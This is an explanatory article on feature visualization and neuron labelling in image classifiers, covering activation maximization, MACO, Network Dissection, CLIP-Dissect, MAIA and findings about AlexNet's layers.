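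h ← h + ε · ∂a(G(h))/∂h

The search also keeps the numbers in h small. It covers only pictures that G can produce, so the results have natural colours and whole objects.

It is hard to tell whether the whole objects in these images come from the neuron or from the generator. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ask whether the network has learned what an entire pepper looks like or only its shiny green skin. Scattered pieces of pepper suggest that it has learned only the skin, although they could also be a side effect of changing pixels one by one. An intact pepper from the generator doesn't show that the network has learned the whole object, because the generator has learned from photographs what peppers look like and might draw a whole one even if the neuron responds only to the skin.

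Every remedy involves a form of this trade-off. Olah and colleagues order the methods by the strength of their prior, meaning the constraint on what images may look like. The scale runs from no constraint, through frequency penalties, random transformations and learned generators, to dataset examples. A stronger prior makes the picture more natural, but the picture then shows less about the network alone. Dataset examples again show the lawn along with the dog.

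### One position, a whole layer or a category

The same procedure can maximize other quantities. In the table, a(i, j, k) is the activation of neuron k at position (i, j) of a layer.

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| A neuron at one position | a(i, j, k) |
| A neuron (all its positions) | sum of a(i, j, k) over i and j |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | sum of a(i, j, k)² over i, j and k |
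| A category | its score, or its probability |

When the optimization maximizes a neuron's activation at one position, the picture can be no larger than the neuron's receptive field. Maximizing the sum of its activations over all positions tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern, because the pattern counts wherever it appears. Olah and colleagues used this sum for most of their images. Maximizing a weighted combination of neurons gives a picture of a direction in activation space. Activation atlases, which are maps of what a layer represents, consist of many such pictures.

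DeepDream, which Google researchers published in 2015, changes an image to maximize the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer. The gradient of a neuron's squared activation a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so neurons that are already more active get more weight. People usually start from a photograph. The textbook chapter *Feature Visualization* describes the program as repeatedly adding the layer's features to the picture, with a dream-like result. For example, a patch that faintly resembles an eye can grow into an eye. The images are striking, but DeepDream is a poor way to study a particular neuron because it amplifies many neurons at once.

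Researchers disagree about whether to maximize a category's score or its probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other categories. If there are only two categories and both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first score to 4 increases the first category's probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the second score to 0. An image can therefore reach a high probability by containing evidence against the other categories. Olah and colleagues found that maximizing the score gave better pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out that an image optimized for the score of "hartebeest", an African antelope, also strongly activates "impala", perhaps even more strongly than "hartebeest". Maximizing the probability brings out what is specific to one category. The choice seems to depend on whether the researcher wants to know what activates an output neuron or what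 distinguishes its category from the others.

### Several sides of one neuron

An optimized image shows one way to activate a neuron strongly, but there may be others. In InceptionV1, the basic image for neuron 4a:143 has eyes and downward curves, so it looks like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together, adding a diversity term that favours differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour were similar enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. The same method produced several kinds of ball for 5a:9, and cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55.

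To measure how different two images are, Olah and colleagues take every pair of neurons in a layer, multiply their activations at each position, and add up the products for each image. The resulting table shows which neurons respond together, regardless of where in the image they do so. The diversity term penalizes images whose tables are similar, so moving the same fur to another corner doesn't reduce the penalty. The term can also add things unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, so a pixel may have changed for a reason other than the neuron's activation.

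Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, let photographs determine the different sides. For an output neuron such as "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, they:

1. ran the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that category through the network and recorded the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each;
2. compressed each list to two numbers, so that photographs the network treats as similar lie close together on a plane;
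3. divided the plane into ten clusters;
4. averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, into a blurry picture;
5. ran activation maximization from each blurry picture instead of from noise.

The ten results for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red ones, and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store" they include rows of fruit, a cashier and the front of the shop. The network sometimes ranked "fig" or "custard apple" above "grocery store" for the fruit pictures. For a neuron in a hidden layer, the method starts from the 1,000 validation photographs or patches that activate it most.

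Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune take the coherent pictures as evidence that the network stores overall structure as well as distinctive details. This evidence is weak, because the blurry starting picture already has a layout and colour scheme taken from real photographs. The researcher also chooses how many sides of a neuron to picture, so a neuron that responds to only one thing would still get ten pictures, although they would presumably look much alike.

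### Why deeper networks give worse pictures

The Fourier recipe works well on InceptionV1 and VGG but produces poor images for large ResNets and vision transformers. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and averaged the strength of their waves. The images contained far more fine detail than real photographs. They did not observe this excess with older networks such as VGG. They suggest that scaling the waves only delays fine detail, and that with very deep networks it eventually appears in the images however many random transformations the program applies.

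MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization) treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). It sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases, so the image has a normal amount of fine detail at every step. It fixes the magnitudes rather than the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO uses 256 steps and two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

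Fel and colleagues tested whether the images depend on the quirks of one network by running other classifiers on them. VGG16 correctly classified 90% of the MACO images made with a ResNet, compared with 20% for the Fourier recipe. MACO images also helped people predict which pictures would activate a network's output neurons, while images from the Fourier recipe made no significant difference.

They also measured the trade-off between how natural the images look and how strongly they activate the neuron, using a vision transformer called FlexiViT. They measured naturalness with FID, a standard measure of how far a set of images is from real photographs (lower is closer).

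| Method | FID | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with cropping and noise | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO with noise only | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO with neither | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier recipe with transformations | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier recipe without transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Within each method, images that excite the network more strongly look less like photographs. But the full version of MACO produces images that excite the network more strongly and look more like photographs than those from the full Fourier recipe.

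MACO assumes that whatever a neuron detects fits into an image with the average mixture of coarse and fine detail found in natural images. But a neuron that detects fine stripes would respond best to an image with more fine detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the natural mixture.

### Matching and sampling instead of maximizing

Activation maximization is still used on current architectures. For example, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one version to hidden layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers, and uses the same procedure to make adversarial examples. But several recent methods no longer search for the image with the highest activation.

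*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to give the image the same spread of activations as real photographs of the target. Suppose a neuron in some layer has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the generated image, and 2, 8 and 4 on a real photograph. VITAL pairs them by rank, so 5 should move towards 8, 1 towards 2, and 3 towards 4. This ignores where the activations occur but takes into account how many are high. It therefore discourages repetition, since an image filled with dog faces would have too many high activations. For neurons in hidden layers, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the chosen neuron. Otherwise, the image for a neuron that responds to birds would also copy the grass around the birds in the photographs.

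Görgün and colleagues tested the images with CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to captions. CLIP's top prediction was the right category for 66.6% of the images VITAL made with a 50-layer ResNet, 12.9% of those MACO made with the same network, and 69.1% of real photographs. VITAL's images are easier to recognize than MACO's, but the method starts from photographs of the category and copies their statistics, so its high score partly reflects those photographs. On Olah and colleagues' scale, VITAL is close to the dataset examples.

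Other methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla et al., 2025) adjusts a text prompt for Stable Diffusion until the resulting image activates the chosen neurons. This limits the search to images that a prompt can produce, which is a problem for neurons that respond to textures or shapes with no name.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave out the prompt. They argue that one best image is the wrong thing to ask for, and that researchers should draw samples from a modified population of natural images:

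q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, a(x) is the neuron's activation and q(x) is how often the image should appear in the sample. Among all distributions with the same average activation, q is the closest to p as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The number β sets how strongly the sample favors high activation. Suppose that 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 4. With β = 0, the sample has the same proportions. With β = 1, they become 43%, 31% and 26%, and with β = 2 they are 3%, 14% and 84%. As β increases further, only the images with the highest activation are left.

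In these terms, activation maximization with a penalty picks the single highest point of a similar distribution, in which the penalty replaces p(x). The image at that point can be quite untypical. For example, the image that best satisfies the smoothness penalty alone is a uniform grey square, which resembles hardly any photograph. The activation can also be far outside the normal range. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an optimized image that activated the face area in a model of the human brain about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did.

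Zhou, Luo and colleagues draw the samples by adding a small push from the activation's gradient at every step of a diffusion model. They tested this on 100 directions from DINOv3, adjusting each method to reach comparable activations. Four people rated how clearly a set of four pictures showed a common subject, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92. However, a clear common subject may still be the wrong one, because the diffusion model, like the generator of 2016, can add parts of the picture that the network doesn't respond to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also concede that a preference for natural images can hide evidence that the network uses but that doesn't look natural.

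## How is every neuron in a network catalogued and named?

Researchers catalogue a network by running the same programs on every neuron and storing the results where others can look them up. Naming the neurons is harder, and the early catalogues mostly left it to the reader. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (2017) has an optimized image for each of the more than 5,000 neurons in layers 3a to 5b of InceptionV1. Only a few neurons in each layer have a caption, such as "billiard balls" in 4b and "dog snouts" in 4d.

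Captions like these get harder to write in the later layers. According to the appendix, neurons that react to several unrelated things first appear in layer 4d. One neuron in 4e reacts to turtle shells, as its picture suggests, but also to fretted instruments. By 5b, the optimized images are mostly "nonsensical collages", and the neurons don't seem to correspond to any particular idea. The appendix recommends checking such neurons against their dataset examples and several different optimized images.

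### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, which did the same for several networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet. OpenAI's announcement says there are eight networks at the start and nine near the end; InfoQ (2020) and Synced reported eight. The collection contains millions of images, according to VentureBeat, and others may reuse them under a Creative Commons license.

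Microscope represents each network as a graph whose nodes are layers, and most nodes contain hundreds of neurons. A visitor chooses a location in the graph and a technique. OpenAI, quoted in Analytics India Magazine, compares the location to where you point a microscope and the technique to the lens. Most techniques work only at one level of detail. For example, an optimized image is usually made for one neuron, and a DeepDream picture for a whole layer.

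Every neuron also has its own web address, which identifies the trained copy of the network someone means. This matters because OpenAI mentions five versions of InceptionV1 alone. For instance, MIT researchers found that neuron 4e:759 responds to jets and white ellipsoids, but their copy was trained to classify scenes, so the finding is no evidence about 4e:759 in a copy trained on ImageNet.

Researchers could already make these pictures with Lucid, the library that Microscope uses, but examining a neuron took minutes. With the catalogue it takes seconds. OpenAI considers this speed essential to some unexpected discoveries, such as the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

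A shared catalogue can also spread errors. If Lucid's recipe produces a misleading picture of a neuron, everyone who opens that neuron's page sees it. Researchers who agree about the neuron after looking at its page have therefore not reached their conclusions independently.

OpenAI later extended Microscope to a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. The Decoder reports that researchers used Microscope to study CLIP's neurons, including one that responds to Spider-Man. OpenAI found most of this network's neurons "readily interpretable", but this was a judgment people made by looking at optimized images and dataset examples.

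Links to Microscope work only while OpenAI keeps the site running, but other people have rebuilt parts of it. Youngjin Shin's playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 neurons and other targets in InceptionV1. Its menu lists single positions, channels, whole layers, category scores, category probabilities and joint targets. Another rebuild, the plainer InceptionV1 catalogue mentioned earlier, carries a warning that its pictures are not definitive labels. For language models, Neuronpedia hosts similar catalogues, many of them for directions rather than neurons.

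### Activation atlases

A catalogue with one page per neuron doesn't show which neurons are active together. A photograph of a dog on a lawn activates many neurons in a layer at once, and the later layers receive the whole combination. Carter (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, announced a different kind of map that Google and OpenAI had developed to show such combinations. The method works as follows:

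1. Run about a million photographs through the network. For each one, pick a position at random and record the activations of all the neurons in one layer at that position. In layer 4c of InceptionV1 this gives a list of 512 numbers.
2. Arrange the lists on a plane so that similar lists are close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. Compute an optimized image for each average, treating it as a direction.

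An atlas looks like a map, on which pictures of fur might gradually change into pictures of grass. Neighbouring cells are similar by design, unlike neighbouring pages in a catalogue, which are usually unrelated because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. An atlas also shows only combinations of neuron activations that occur in real photographs.

However, a cell is an average over many photographs, so it can hide a rare combination or blend two that landed close together. Its place on the plane also depends on the program that arranged the lists. A cell changes if someone repeats the procedure with different settings, whereas a neuron is a fixed part of the network with weights that a researcher can trace. Atlases are therefore useful for an overview of a layer but less suited to supporting claims that others need to check.

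### Naming a neuron by measuring overlap

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels neurons using a measurement instead of captions written by a person. It treats each neuron as if it outlined something in a photograph, and compares its outlines with ones people have drawn.

The outlines come from Broden, a collection of 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. The concepts are colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

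For each neuron, the procedure is:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. A fifth-layer neuron in AlexNet has 169 positions per image, or about 10.7 million activations over all of Broden, so about 53,000 of them are above T.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between positions smoothly. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map is above T. The marked pixels are the neuron's mask.
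4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are in both the mask and the concept's label by the number that are in at least one of them.
5. Give the neuron the name of the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, count the neuron as a detector of that concept.

Written as a formula, the score of neuron k for concept c is:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the neuron's mask in an image, L is the area labelled with the concept, and |·| counts pixels. IoU stands for intersection over union. The sums run over all images in the collection that have labels of the relevant kind. For instance, an image without any texture labels is left out when the concept is stripes, so it doesn't lower the neuron's IoU.

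Suppose a neuron's masks contain 2,000 pixels, people have labelled 4,000 pixels as "lamp", and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 2,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 5,600 pixels, so the score is 400 / 5,600 = 0.071. The neuron counts as a lamp detector because its score is above 0.04, even though 80% of the pixels in its masks are not on a lamp and the masks miss 90% of the lamp pixels.

The cut-off of 0.04 is quite low. Most of the examples on Bau and colleagues' project page score between about 0.06 and 0.29, and those neurons were selected for display. They report that a different cut-off changes how many neurons count as detectors but not which networks have more of them, so the cut-off is safer for comparing networks than for deciding what a particular neuron does.

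The 0.5% threshold affects which names neurons get. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a mask of 0.5% can score at most 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, even when every pixel in it is correct, so very common concepts are unlikely to be chosen as names. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25% to 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). At the loosest thresholds, a neuron sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses were both named "brown". At 0.5%, they had different names. Both neurons do respond to brown things, so the name a neuron gets at the tight threshold describes only its strongest responses.

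The method can also only assign names from Broden's list of concepts. The list has no concept for the corner of a room, so a neuron that detects one gets no suitable name. A neuron that detects only the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to be given that name. The method tests neurons one at a time, so it misses any concept that a group of neurons represents jointly.

### What the measurements found in AlexNet

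To check the names, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene. People had already described its neurons in a few words after looking at the image patches that activated them most. Other people then saw 15 highly activating patches per neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. The last two columns of the table give the share of phrases they accepted, counting only neurons for which people had found a valid description.

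| Layer | Neurons people could describe | Colours | Textures | Objects | People's phrases accepted | Network Dissection's names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

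Zhou and colleagues counted the neurons that detect colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, using people's descriptions rather than the automatic names. People could describe 882 of the 1,376 neurons, or 64%. Colour and texture neurons dominate the first two layers, and object neurons are the largest group from the third layer on.

Network Dissection does worst in the first layer, where neurons often detect edges but Broden offers only colours and textures as labels. Even in the fifth layer, people accepted the automatic names of 71% of 194 neurons, or about 138, which is just over half of the layer's 256.

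Sometimes the automatic name and the human one differ, but neither is clearly wrong. People called one fourth-layer neuron "windows", while the program labelled it with the texture "chequered". People called another "horizontal lines", and the program labelled it "crosswalk". Fifteen patches aren't enough to decide between such names, because a grid of windows is also a chequered pattern.

What a network learned to classify has a large effect on the counts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of workshop slides, give these numbers of object detectors:

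| Network | Trained on | Neurons that detect an object | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fifth layer | Scenes (365 kinds) | 81 of 256 | 40 |
| AlexNet, fifth layer | ImageNet's objects | 49 of 256 | 21 |
| ResNet | Scenes (365 kinds) | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet | ImageNet's objects | 858 | 75 |

Training on scenes gives more kinds of object detector than training on objects, probably because scenes consist of objects, so detecting a bed helps to recognize a bedroom. The scene networks were trained without labels for objects such as beds. In ImageNet, "dog" is already close to the label itself, and many categories are dog breeds, which require finer distinctions than Broden's list contains.

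ResNet has nearly ten times as many detectors as AlexNet when both are trained on scenes, but only about twice as many different objects. On average, nine of its neurons are named after the same object. These neurons may differ in ways the list doesn't cover, such as the angle from which they detect a car. Zhou and colleagues warn that even the number of different concepts may favour large networks, since a network with more neurons has more chances to match a concept.

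Networks that learn without human labels have fewer object detectors than those trained with labels. Bau and colleagues tested versions of AlexNet that learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, predict sounds from video frames, or add colour to grey pictures. These networks had many texture detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which is reassuring for the method because that network's input contains no colour. The researchers suggest that neurons come to represent whatever a task requires.

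Training a network on a new task often changes what its neurons detect, and therefore their names. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 neurons in the fifth layer, 139 kept their name. One that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. The old and new concepts often had similar shapes, textures or colours. When a network trained on scenes was instead retrained on ImageNet, 135 neurons kept their name and several of the others became dog detectors.

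### Would any other direction do as well?

All of these catalogues assume that a neuron is a sensible thing to name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave a reason to doubt this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For AlexNet and for networks that read handwritten digits, they collected the images that most activated single neurons and the images that most activated random directions (combinations of neurons with randomly chosen weights). In both kinds of network, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a neuron.

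"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual neurons. If this is right, a "lamp neuron" is only one of countless directions that look meaningful, and a catalogue with a page for every neuron covers an arbitrary selection of them.

Two neurons are enough to see what is at stake. Suppose that A has an activation of 10 on photographs of lamps and 0 on photographs of dogs, and that B has the reverse. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which replaces A and B with two new quantities:

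P = 0.71A + 0.71B, Q = −0.71A + 0.71B

| Photograph | A | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Dog | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

P and Q contain the same information as A and B, and the next layer could rotate them back and compute the same result. But P is equally high for lamps and dogs, so it would be a poor candidate for a catalogue entry. The question is whether trained networks resemble this example, or whether their equivalents of P and Q would have clear meanings of their own.

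Bau and colleagues tested this on the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They applied a random rotation to all 256 axes, computed the 256 new quantities for every image and position, and ran Network Dissection on them as if they were neurons. The number of different concepts fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if any direction were as good as any other. When they applied the rotation gradually, the number decreased as the rotation increased.

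The rotation didn't remove any information the network needed. Zhou and colleagues showed this by retraining AlexNet's three fully connected layers on the rotated output. Accuracy on 365 kinds of scene rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without rotation. They also repeated the rotation ten times for each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of concepts dropped in both, but it dropped more in the scene version, which had more concepts to start with.

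The two studies' results differ partly because they used different evidence. Szegedy and colleagues judged a small number of top images by eye, while Network Dissection scores the strongest 0.5% of activations over the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues found a direction for heads in the rotated layer whose top images looked highly consistent, but over the whole collection it overlapped with heads less than the best single neuron did. A few top images can look consistent by luck or because the direction weights one good neuron heavily.

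The rotation experiment is good evidence that neurons differ from random directions, at least in this layer of AlexNet.

ReLU is a likely cause, since it sets negative values to zero for each neuron separately and so treats the neurons' own axes differently from other directions. But the experiment compares neurons only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction might still match "lamp" better than any neuron does. The later dispute over single neurons is mostly about such directions.

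Training methods also affect how well neurons line up with concepts. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while slightly raising its accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it lets a network rotate its axes more freely as it learns.

### How good are the detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) accepted that some neurons are selective but argued against calling them object detectors. They used two measures from signal detection theory to test neurons in VGG-16 and InceptionV1 that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors. The hit rate is the share of images with the object on which the neuron is active, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without the object on which it is active. The neurons had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

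Even a modest false-alarm rate matters when an object is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a bus, and a neuron is active on 60 of those and on 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 photographs. If all we know is that the neuron is active, the photograph probably doesn't contain a bus, even though the ten photographs that activate the neuron most strongly may all show buses.

These results are compatible with those of Network Dissection, which names a neuron using only the strongest 0.5% of its activations and requires little overlap between even those and the named concept. A name like "bus" can be a fair summary of what activates a neuron most strongly but a bad guide to what its ordinary activations mean, and a reader of a catalogue can easily assume the name describes those too.

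A name based on overlap also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to recognize anything. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues therefore combined the names with ablation, which means disabling neurons and measuring the effect. For example, they measured how well a scene classifier still recognizes ski resorts after losing a few neurons that detect snow, mountains, trees and houses. They conclude that the neurons reveal which visual concepts matter for which scenes. They also note that the approach depends on interpretable neurons emerging during training, and that training networks to have more of them is an open problem.

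### Descriptions in ordinary language

Later systems try to escape the fixed list of concepts. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, writes a short phrase for each neuron. They first collected descriptions of neurons from people and trained a model to describe the image regions that activate a neuron. MILAN then looks for the description d with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

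Here E is the set of image regions, p(d | E) is how likely the description is for those regions, p(d) is how likely it is for any neuron, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The second term penalizes phrases that would fit almost anything. For example, if "objects" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "striped lampshades" has 0.02 and 0.0001, then with λ = 1 the scores are log 2 = 0.7 and log 200 = 5.3. MILAN therefore picks "striped lampshades", although "objects" is more likely for these regions.

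CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs neither outlines nor human descriptions of neurons. It takes a set of unlabelled photographs and a long list of words, and uses CLIP to calculate how well every word matches every photograph. It then looks for the word whose pattern of matches is most like the neuron's pattern of activations. Here is a small example with three photographs:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
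|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| CLIP's match with "lamp" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CLIP's match with "dog" | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

CLIP scores how well each photograph matches each word in a list. If the scores for "lamp" are high on the photographs that strongly activate a neuron, "lamp" becomes the neuron's name. The list can contain thousands of words, and a researcher can replace it without labelling any pixels. But CLIP compares words with whole photographs, so if lamps usually stand on tables, it may be hard to tell a lamp neuron from a table neuron. CLIP's mistakes also end up in the names.

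The method is practical for small projects. *Visualizing Intermediate Neurons of Convolutional Neural Networks via CLIP-Dissect*, which came out of a summer project at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, applies it to ResNet-50 and puts the results in a catalogue that anyone can browse by model, layer and neuron.

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect both work from a fixed set of photographs, so when a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on lawns, neither can create new images to test whether it responds to the dog or the lawn. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an agent that can run such experiments, built on a language model that also accepts images. It can look up a neuron's dataset examples, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activation on the results. In this case, it can generate a dog on a beach and a lawn without a dog,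 compare the activations and revise its hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues caution that MAIA still needs supervision, partly because it sometimes looks for evidence that confirms its first guess.

SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2025, puts less weight on giving each neuron one phrase. It uses a model such as CLIP to convert a neuron's dataset examples into a list of numbers that represents their content. A researcher can then search a whole network for neurons whose examples match a typed phrase, or look for neurons that are similar to each other. The results still depend on the most activating examples.

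### Scoring a description

Most neurons have no known correct description, so researchers have to test descriptions indirectly. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's phrases with what people wrote about the same neurons. This shows whether MILAN can replace a human annotator, but the annotators saw the same highly activating regions and could make the same mistakes.

Neurons with a known meaning allow a stricter test. Oikarinen and Weng used a classifier's output neurons, where the right name is the category each neuron represents. Rott Shaham and colleagues built artificial neurons that respond to a chosen concept, then checked whether their system, MAIA, could identify that concept. However, a method can do well on these neurons and still fail on a hidden neuron that responds to several things.

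A description of an ordinary neuron can be tested by how well it predicts what activates the neuron. In 2024, Kopf and colleagues proposed generating new images from the description and checking whether they activate the neuron more than control images do. Rott Shaham and colleagues used a similar test and found that MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as those of human experts. The result also depends on the image generator, since a poor picture of a "striped lampshade" may fail to activate a neuron that does detect striped lampshades.

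High activation on matching images also doesn't show that the description is specific enough. Suppose a collection has 5,000 photographs of animals, including 1,000 of dogs, and a neuron is active on only 100 photographs, all of dogs. Both "dog" and "animal" fit every photograph that activates the neuron, so a score based only on those photographs gives both names 100%. Intersection over union gives "dog" the higher score, 100 / 1,000 = 0.10, compared with 100 / 5,000 = 0.02 for "animal". Even "dog" is too broad, and its score is low because the neuron is inactive on 900 of the dog photographs.

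Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this concern into a general test in 2025. They drastically changed the concept labels and recalculated the scores that researchers commonly use to evaluate descriptions. Many of the scores hardly changed, which means that they can't distinguish a good description from a much worse one. Published results for different naming systems are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same score, and even a high score may not be good evidence that the names are accurate.

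Written descriptions may also lose information that the pictures contain. In the bird experiment by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra did slightly worse with a written description than with the most activating photographs. It concerned directions in a recent model rather than neurons in AlexNet, but the result is a reason to keep showing the photographs next to the name in catalogues.

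## What has been found inside AlexNet?

From one layer of AlexNet to the next, neurons respond to larger and more specific things. The table gives typical examples.

| Layer | What neurons respond to | How researchers found out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges, stripes, blobs of colour | Weights shown as pictures |
| 2 | Corners, combinations of edges and colours | Deconvnet |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh, printed text | Deconvnet |
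| 4 | Dogs' faces, birds' legs, flowers | Deconvnet, live video |
| 5 | Dogs in many poses, keyboards, human and animal faces | Deconvnet, live video, optimized images |
| 6 and 7 | Varied mixtures that are hard to describe | Optimized images |

Most of the examples for layers 2 to 5 come from Zeiler and Fergus, who made deconvnet pictures of randomly chosen neurons in their own redesigned AlexNet. But people's descriptions of neurons in the original architecture follow a similar progression from colours to objects. Zhou and colleagues found in 2014 that neurons for object parts were most common around the fourth layer of the version trained on ImageNet.

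This is only a tendency. Some fourth-layer neurons already respond to dogs' faces, and the fifth-layer neuron in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures responds to grass.

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the fifth layer responds similarly to the same part of different faces. In five photographs of dogs, they covered the left eye, the right eye, the nose or random patches, and recorded which activations rose and which fell. They compared the dogs in pairs and scored how often the changes went in opposite directions. The score was 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random patches, so covering an eye has a fairly consistent effect. In layer 7 the difference almost disappeared, perhaps because that layer mostly separates breeds. Five dogs is a very small sample, though, and the result for the nose is within the margin of error.

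AlexNet can classify images almost as well without layer 7, a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons. When Zeiler and Fergus retrained the network without it, the top-5 error rose only from 18.1% to 18.4%. Leaving out layers 6 and 7 raised the error to 22.4%, leaving out layers 3 and 4 instead raised it to 22.1%, and leaving out all four raised it to 50.1%. These were new networks that could make up for the missing layers during training, so the experiment doesn't show what layer 7 does in the original.

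### Edges on one card, colours on the other

AlexNet's first layer has 48 filters on each of its two graphics cards. On one card they became mostly colourless edges and stripes, and on the other mostly blobs of colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which card developed which type could vary.

The design doesn't require this division. Both cards receive the same pixels and have the same number of filters. But a second-layer neuron takes input only from first-layer neurons on its own card, and the two halves don't exchange information until the third layer.

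In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) call a separated stretch of layers like this a branch. They found that the division continues in AlexNet's second layer. It also appeared when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained such networks on photographs of scenes.

They suspect a feedback loop during training. If one card happens to start with slightly more useful colour filters, combining colours becomes more useful in that card's second layer, which in turn makes further colour filters more useful. Edge filters would come to dominate the other card in the same way.

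A feedback loop could amplify any chance difference, however, so it doesn't explain why the cards always divide up colour and edges. Voss and colleagues therefore looked for the same division in InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. They took the weights between these layers, ignored the signs, and applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. Here is an invented example with two second-layer neurons, P and Q:

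| First-layer neuron | Weight to P | Weight to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 5 | −1 |
| Horizontal edge | −4 | 1 |
| Red blob | 1 | 5 |
| Blue blob | −1 | −4 |

If we ignore the signs, the rows differ mainly in whether a neuron connects strongly to P or to Q, and this separates the edges from the colours. In InceptionV1, the strongest pattern also separated colour from black and white. The next strongest seemed to be frequency, meaning how fine the detail is.

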